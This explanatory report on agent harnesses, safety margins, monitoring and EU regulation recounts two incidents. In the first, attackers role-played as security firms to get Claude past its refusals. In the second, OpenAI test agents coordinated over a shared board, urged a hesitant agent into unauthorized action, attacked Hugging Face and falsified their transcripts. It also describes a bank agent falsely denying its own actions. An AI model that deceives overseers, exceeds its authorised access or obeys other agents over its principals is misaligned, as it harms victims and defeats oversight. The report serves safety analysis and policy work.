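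Composition therefore hid the purpose of the work and let several operations run at once, some for days. It added little new hacking technique, since the tools were mostly standard security programs that anyone can download, and the group mainly built the connections between them. Claude did most of the skilled work, such as looking for weaknesses, writing code to exploit them and sorting the stolen data. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the major steps. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours, and the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the next step.

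Claude complied partly because the operators claimed to work for legitimate security firms that were testing their clients' defences. Anthropic considers this role-play the key to getting past the model's training, but someone could tell the same lie in an ordinary chat. The case therefore can't show how much splitting up the work contributed by itself, although the experiments by Jones and colleagues make it plausible that it helped.

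Claude's mistakes also held the operation back. It often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic regards this as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. A more accurate model in the same harness would presumably reduce that obstacle, so a group like this could become more dangerous just by changing the model. Anthropic was assessing the misuse of its own product, and it could see only the part of the operation that passed through Claude.

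### The Hugging Face incident

In the July 2026 incident, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. The test used a set of difficult tasks called ExploitGym and weaker safeguards than OpenAI's products have. Nobody set out to build a harmful system. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, had no part in the test.

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. However, they all used the same internal service for installing software, and some discovered that they could leave messages for one another there. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the main message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face.

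Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. They had already worked out how to produce the expected answers, but they believed an automated scorer would also check how they had found them. METR thinks they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. The scorer didn't make that check, so the attack didn't improve their scores.

Communication let the agents divide the work and build on one another's discoveries. One agent became a coordinator and sent about a tenth of all assignments during its active periods. Others risked failing their own tasks to run experiments the group could learn from. METR concluded that the agents reached milestones that none could have reached alone. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) similarly says that pooling work and computing power gave the agents capabilities well beyond those of any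 single agent.

A simple calculation shows how communication can make a rare discovery matter. Suppose each agent has a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding a way around some restriction, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of 1,200 agents finds it is

$$1-0.999^{1200}\approx 0.70$$

All the agents can benefit from the discovery if they share a message board, but only one or two are likely to if they are isolated. An evaluator who tests 20 isolated agents has only about a 2% chance of seeing the discovery.

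The agents also influenced one another's decisions. In one exchange OpenAI describes, an agent recognized that running its code on Hugging Face's systems would be unauthorized, and paused. Another agent then told it to proceed and gave it a six-minute deadline. OpenAI found that agents didn't consistently distrust goals from other agents, and that some stopped working on their own tasks to gather access and information for the group.

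But the individual models weren't safe to begin with. The agents found the security flaws on their own and kept looking for ways to cheat. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release. OpenAI later found that unauthorized communication and attempts to probe the test environment had become more common during training that contributed to this model. The test's design also encouraged this behavior. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board during the incident. Combining the models into a larger system turned an existing tendency to cheat into a large, coordinated attack.

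The incident also gives only limited support to the patchwork hypothesis, since these agents were copies of a few models and lacked the complementary skills it requires. The investigation didn't include a matching set of isolated agents, so how much their cooperation added is a matter of judgement. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. OpenAI could redact non-public information, though METR states that, except where its report notes otherwise, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions.

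### Safeguards in the harness

A harness can also make a system safer than its model would be alone. Software can limit an agent's tools, isolate it from other systems, require approval for risky actions and record everything it does. These controls can work even when the model makes a bad decision.

In the simulated bank, the reviewer reduced the violation rate from 9.6% in the plain tool loop to 6.4%. Huyut had expected it to block legitimate actions as well, but the agent failed to do something required in 1.6% of cases without it and 1.4% with it. The system used about 1.8 times as many input tokens with the reviewer.

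The reviewer was the same model as the agent, so it probably shared the agent's mistakes and couldn't correct them. The agents often miscounted the days in which a customer may withdraw from a loan, and they handled 66.7% of those cases correctly with or without a reviewer. A few lines of ordinary code can count the days reliably and block a late withdrawal regardless of the model's output. The simulation carried out every action an agent requested, so it shows what the agents would do without such limits.

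A reviewer can also replace one kind of failure with another. In Gringras's study, the critic made models slightly less sycophantic, but their accuracy fell from 84.9% to 67.9% on bias questions where the passage clearly gave the answer. In another experiment, strong instructions to look for bias made models more likely to answer that the question couldn't be settled, even when it could. A bank whose reviewer behaved that way would make fewer forbidden payments but would also turn away customers with valid claims.

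Logs need to record the agent's actions as well as its conversations. In about 26% of the bank's violations, the agent denied doing something it had just done. Typically, it processed a withdrawal after the deadline and then told the customer that the deadline had passed. Someone reading only the conversation would have seen a correct refusal, but the action log showed the violation. The customer's messages were scripted, and in these cases the second message assumed that the agent had refused, which may have encouraged the false denials.

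The ExploitGym agents went further and tried to falsify their records. They found a way to make a transcript show a different command from the one they had run. METR found such substitutions, all on a small scale, in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. A reliable log therefore has to come from software the agents can't alter.

Isolation can fail through a single shared component, as it did at OpenAI. After the incident, the company began to separate its test environments more strictly, restrict internet access and use more computation to monitor its models' reasoning. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* claims that its production guardrails would have recognized the activity as unsafe. If so, the incident is partly evidence of what happens when a developer leaves such safeguards out, but this is OpenAI's assessment of its own safeguards.

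People also have to act on what a monitoring system finds. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed and failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. In late May, one OpenAI team noticed instances of forbidden internet access and an agent using a message board. The leaders who responded to a security incident on 5 July didn't know how significant the messages were. OpenAI rebuilt the shared service, which happened to erase the board, and resumed the tests. By 8 July, the agents had built another board.

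All these safeguards depend on who controls the harness. A bank can build limits into its own system, and OpenAI can isolate its own tests. The espionage group wrote its harness to get around Claude's refusals, so it had no reason to include limits that would hinder it. Anthropic had to rely on the model's training and on monitoring from its side of the API.

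## Where tests and rules should attach

A developer can test a model only in the harnesses that exist at the time. Customers may use the model for another year in harnesses written after the test, and they have no reason to choose one that does worse. Apart from measurement error and cheating, a test result is therefore a lower bound on what people will eventually get out of the model. The developer can allow for this by leaving a margin. A regulator could also test finished agents, or someone could monitor the networks in which agents work together.

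### Choosing a margin

Suppose a developer decides that a model needs tighter safeguards once agents built on it can complete 50% of a set of harmful tasks. In testing, the agents complete 30%. Later harnesses might add 10 points, bringing the score to 40%, or 25 points, bringing it to 55%. Since the developer can't know which will happen, it can choose to act at a score below 50%, with the difference serving as a safety margin.

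| Margin | Score that triggers safeguards | Decision at 30% | If harnesses later add 10 points | If harnesses later add 25 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | Release | Safe, at 40% | Over the threshold, at 55% |
| 15 points | 35% | Release | Safe, at 40% | Over the threshold, at 55% |
| 25 points | 25% | Restrict | Restriction was unnecessary | Restriction was justified |

The widest margin covers the dangerous case, but it also restricts a model that might have stayed at 40%. If the developer estimates a one-in-five chance of the larger gain, restricting the model is worthwhile when the harm prevented in that case would be more than five times the benefits lost through the restriction.

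The test result is also uncertain. If the 30% comes from 15 successes on 50 tasks, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 44%, and even the smaller gain would take the model past the threshold. The developer also has to specify how many attempts count. An agent with a 30% success rate has a 51% chance of succeeding at least once in two independent attempts. For someone who can retry unnoticed and recognize a success, the model is therefore over the threshold even with the current harness.

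Earlier comparisons suggest roughly how large the margin should be. On coding tasks, a richer harness usually added between zero and ten points to the score of a simple, working loop, so a 15-point margin would probably have been enough. That margin wouldn't have covered the gap of up to 28 points for Claude Opus 4.7 on general-assistant questions, or the much larger gaps on ARC-AGI-3. A developer that tries several good harnesses before release can justify a smaller margin. But no reasonable margin would cover a task like the *Blow Out* question, which the model never answered correctly in the old harness and nearly always answered correctly in the new one.

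METR used a margin based on time when it assessed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model. It assessed whether OpenAI's models could, within six months, speed up AI research more than tenfold or keep themselves running independently of humans. The model's 50% time horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes. METR estimated a range of plausible growth rates from OpenAI's past models and projected them forward. A value near the top of the projected range was 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026, about five times the measured horizon. METR judged that even a 20-hour horizon would be too short for either danger.

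METR also checked whether it had missed a better harness. Codex seemed to do much worse than METR's own harness, with a horizon of less than an hour. A simple harness with automatic compaction also did worse, although the task sets weren't identical. Leaving out seven faulty tasks raised the horizon to 3 hours 28 minutes, and counting cheating as success raised it to 3 hours 50 minutes. A fivefold margin easily covers corrections of this size.

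A break in the trend could exceed the margin, and METR said it couldn't rule one out. It's hard to tell whether the bound held, because METR's three estimates for the later GPT-5.6 Sol fell on both sides of it.

METR treats benchmark results as a rough upper bound on real-world ability, because agents that solve hour-long coding problems have made disastrous mistakes when stocking a vending machine. Test results can underestimate an agent's ability because harnesses improve, or overestimate it because real work is messier. An evaluator can't assume that the two errors cancel out, since a better harness may be what helps an agent cope with messy work.

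### Testing the model or the finished agent

The practical argument for testing the model and restricting it with a margin for what a harness might add is strong, because thousands of products may use the same model and one decision by its developer affects all of them. For an open-weight model, a restriction can only work before release. The main objection is that nobody knows the right margin. A small margin would not cover the rare new architecture that people were worried about. If the margin is large enough for every conceivable harness, it could keep a useful model from people who would only have used ordinary harnesses.

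A regulator could instead test and license the assembled system. This works best when a known company runs a fairly stable agent in a job with strict rules. In Huyut's simulated bank, the Qwen model followed the rules less often when it had to search for them. A test of the bank's own system could have found this problem, which a test of the model alone would have missed. A licence would also make clear who is responsible for the agent's actions.

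The main objection to licensing is that there are too many systems and they change too quickly. Combining 50 models with the 243 harnesses that Bai and colleagues could assemble would give 12,150 systems, and changing one setting turns one system into another. A licence that covered only the tested version would lapse with every update, but if it also covered later versions, the regulator would again need a margin for changes it hadn't seen. Malicious operators, such as the group behind the 2025 espionage campaign, would also be unlikely to apply for a licence. Licensing therefore makes most sense for operators that an authority already supervises, such as banks, though the authority would still have to decide which changes require a new test.

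### Watching the network

Tomašev and colleagues propose monitoring and limiting what agents do together. Agents would trade services in a controlled market, and every connection to the internet, financial systems or other outside infrastructure would pass through a monitored gate. Each agent, and any agent it helped to create, would have an unforgeable cryptographic identity linked to its legal owner. Before taking on a high-risk task, an agent might have to deposit money that it would lose if an independent overseer found it had acted maliciously or negligently.

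Software would monitor groups of agents for sudden jumps in the problems they can solve, especially when a group is also gathering resources and coordinating more closely. A spike in benchmark scores or the rapid creation of new agents could trigger a quarantine and strict limits on computing power. Automatic circuit breakers, like those that halt trading on a stock exchange, could first slow particular agents and, if necessary, pause all non-essential activity. Operators would keep some triggers secret, because agents could learn to stay just below a known limit.

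This approach could catch dangers that arise only when agents interact, even if every agent has passed its own test. In the Hugging Face incident, for example, a monitor that stopped the run when the agents began exchanging messages could have prevented the attack.

The main objection is that the scheme covers only agents in the market, and someone with an open-weight model and a free harness can stay out of that market. Safety checks also make agents slower and more expensive, so careful builders could lose business to careless ones. Tomašev and colleagues suggest safety certificates that would let careful builders charge more, but they accept that the costs and risks of complex tasks are often hard to estimate in advance.

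They also describe a "leakage problem". The market is economically valuable only if agents can affect the outside world, but every connection that lets them do so could also let them cause harm. Human approval might not be enough, because a capable network could overwhelm or manipulate the people giving it. Powerful people or the network itself could also take over central controls. Many of the proposed measures haven't been fully developed. The monitoring seems most practical inside a single company, which can impose it on all its agents without anyone else's agreement.

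### The European Code of Practice

European rules for the most advanced models mainly follow the first approach, though they also take account of the systems built around a model. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out safety commitments that developers can sign to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, developers can also show compliance in other ways, and full enforcement, including fines, begins on 2 August 2026.

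The safety commitments apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes a model is in this class if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (individual arithmetic steps). According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, the drafters assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have such models.

The commitments apply to models rather than AI systems, but signatories also have to consider the system architectures and other software that people can reasonably be expected to use with a model. Their tests must use state-of-the-art elicitation, for example by adapting the harness, tools and amount of computation. At a minimum, signatories have to match the elicitation skills of people who might misuse the model, and test with harnesses and tools comparable to those they expect in normal use. For a developer concerned about espionage, matching those skills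 probably means building something like the harness that attackers used with Claude in 2025.

Signatories also have to apply a safety margin that allows for poor elicitation, later improvements in capability and ways around the safeguards. The Code of Practice doesn't give a number, but it lists the historical accuracy of similar assessments as one consideration. A developer could use its own record to set the margin. If later harnesses had added less than ten points to the scores of nine of its last ten models and 25 points to the other's, a ten-point margin would have been enough for all but one.

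Retesting matters because outsiders have much more time to improve a harness than the original testers had. Samwald and colleagues consider at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations, while a model may be on sale for a year. Signatories must update their risk report if they have reasonable grounds to believe its justification for accepting the risk no longer holds. Possible grounds include new tools, more computation per task, and material changes in how AI systems use the model. Signatories must also update the reports for their most capable models every six months, with some exceptions. After release, independent evaluators get free access to the model, including a version with the fewest safeguards, so they can repeat an old test in a new harness.

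These commitments leave developers a lot of discretion. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares them with what eight developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, reported about elicitation for their models. The reported measures include flexible token limits in cyber tests and pass@5 results in tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. These measures give a model more computation or more attempts, but they don't show how it would perform with a different architecture.

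Outside evaluators may also have to rely on the developer's word. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI assured METR that it had shared any elicitation techniques or internal tools known to improve performance drastically. METR relied on this assurance without verifying it, and OpenAI had to approve the report before publication. Even if the assurance was accurate, it covered only techniques that OpenAI knew about at the time.

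### A harness uses no training compute

Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a model provider's duties only if the modification uses more than one-third of the original training compute. Writing a harness uses no training compute, so it doesn't trigger those duties, however much it improves the agent.

The same improvement can therefore lead to different duties depending on who makes it. Suppose a new harness adds 25 points to a model's score on a hacking test. If the model's developer releases the harness and has signed the Code of Practice, it probably has to reassess the risks first. Under the Code, versions with different tools are versions of the same model, and a deliberate change that undermines the earlier risk assessment requires a full new assessment before release.

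If an outsider publishes the harness, the developer has to update its risk report within a reasonable time after learning of the problem. The developer might find out late, because searching public forums and software repositories is only one suggested form of monitoring. The outsider doesn't become a model provider, although other parts of the AI Act may apply to the finished AI system.

The threshold also excludes most small changes to a model's weights. The enhancements that Davidson and colleagues reviewed usually take far less compute than that to create. According to *EU AI Act unpacked 27*, a guide by the law firm Freshfields, the underlying test is whether a modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission assumes that modifications above the one-third threshold do so. Training compute is a poor indicator of this if changes that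 use little compute can greatly increase what a model can do.

A high threshold still makes sense because the Commission wants most developers to be able to build on existing models without heavy duties, and developers can count training compute much more easily than they can predict a gain in capability. A company that crosses the threshold by modifying a model with systemic risk takes on all the duties for that class, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. If writing a harness had the same effect, the two or three people behind a free coding tool might have to assess the weapons risks of a model they didn't train and can't inspect.

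The European Commission (2025) can also designate a model as having systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models, even if its training compute is below the usual threshold. A harness that made a small model unexpectedly powerful might lead to this designation, but the duties would then fall on the model's developer, who may have had nothing to do with the harness.

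### Describing the harness behind a score

Regulators and customers can't interpret an agent's score properly without knowing which harness produced it. Zhang and colleagues propose publishing a "Harness Card" with every score. The card would describe where the agent ran, its budget and tools, how it selected and shortened its context, and its loop and retry rules, logs, checks and permissions. To compare models, they recommend either running every model in the same locked harness or testing at least two models in each of at least two harnesses.

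On SWE-bench Pro, six leading models scored within 4.9 points of one another in a standardized harness. The best of them, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 45.9% there and 55.4% in Claude Code. Comparing the 55.4% with the other models' standardized scores would credit the model with 9.5 points that came from the harness.

A locked harness can still give a misleading ranking, because any standard harness suits some models better than others. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, a different model came first in each of the three harnesses, though the leads were small enough that chance may explain some of the changes. Li and colleagues found a much larger effect with Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra.

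A developer testing for dangerous capabilities should report the best result it can get with any harness, because a locked harness can understate what the model can do. It should also report the locked-harness result for comparison. ARC Prize already publishes two scores of roughly this kind. If developers reported both results for every model and repeated the tests as harnesses improved, they would also build the record they need to choose a safety margin.

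Disclosure doesn't stop a developer from choosing its harness after seeing the results. A company that wants to advertise its model can publish the highest score, and one that wants to avoid a safety threshold can publish the lowest. Suppose a developer tries ten equally good harnesses, and random error in each score has a standard deviation of five points. The lowest score will be almost eight points below the true value on average, even if the Harness Card is accurate. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that disclosure alone may not prevent this selection. Requiring developers to report every harness they tried would help, as would letting an outside evaluator choose the harness. There is also no agreed measure of how much two harnesses differ, so a developer could present two nearly identical ones as an independent check.

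A detailed description of a harness for hacking or weapons tests could also help people who want to misuse the model. Under the commitments Samwald and colleagues drafted, developers give the EU's AI Office a description of how they elicited the model's abilities and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The public gets at most a summary, without details that would weaken safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. Harness Cards could likewise be fully public for ordinary benchmarks and confidential for tests of dangerous abilities.
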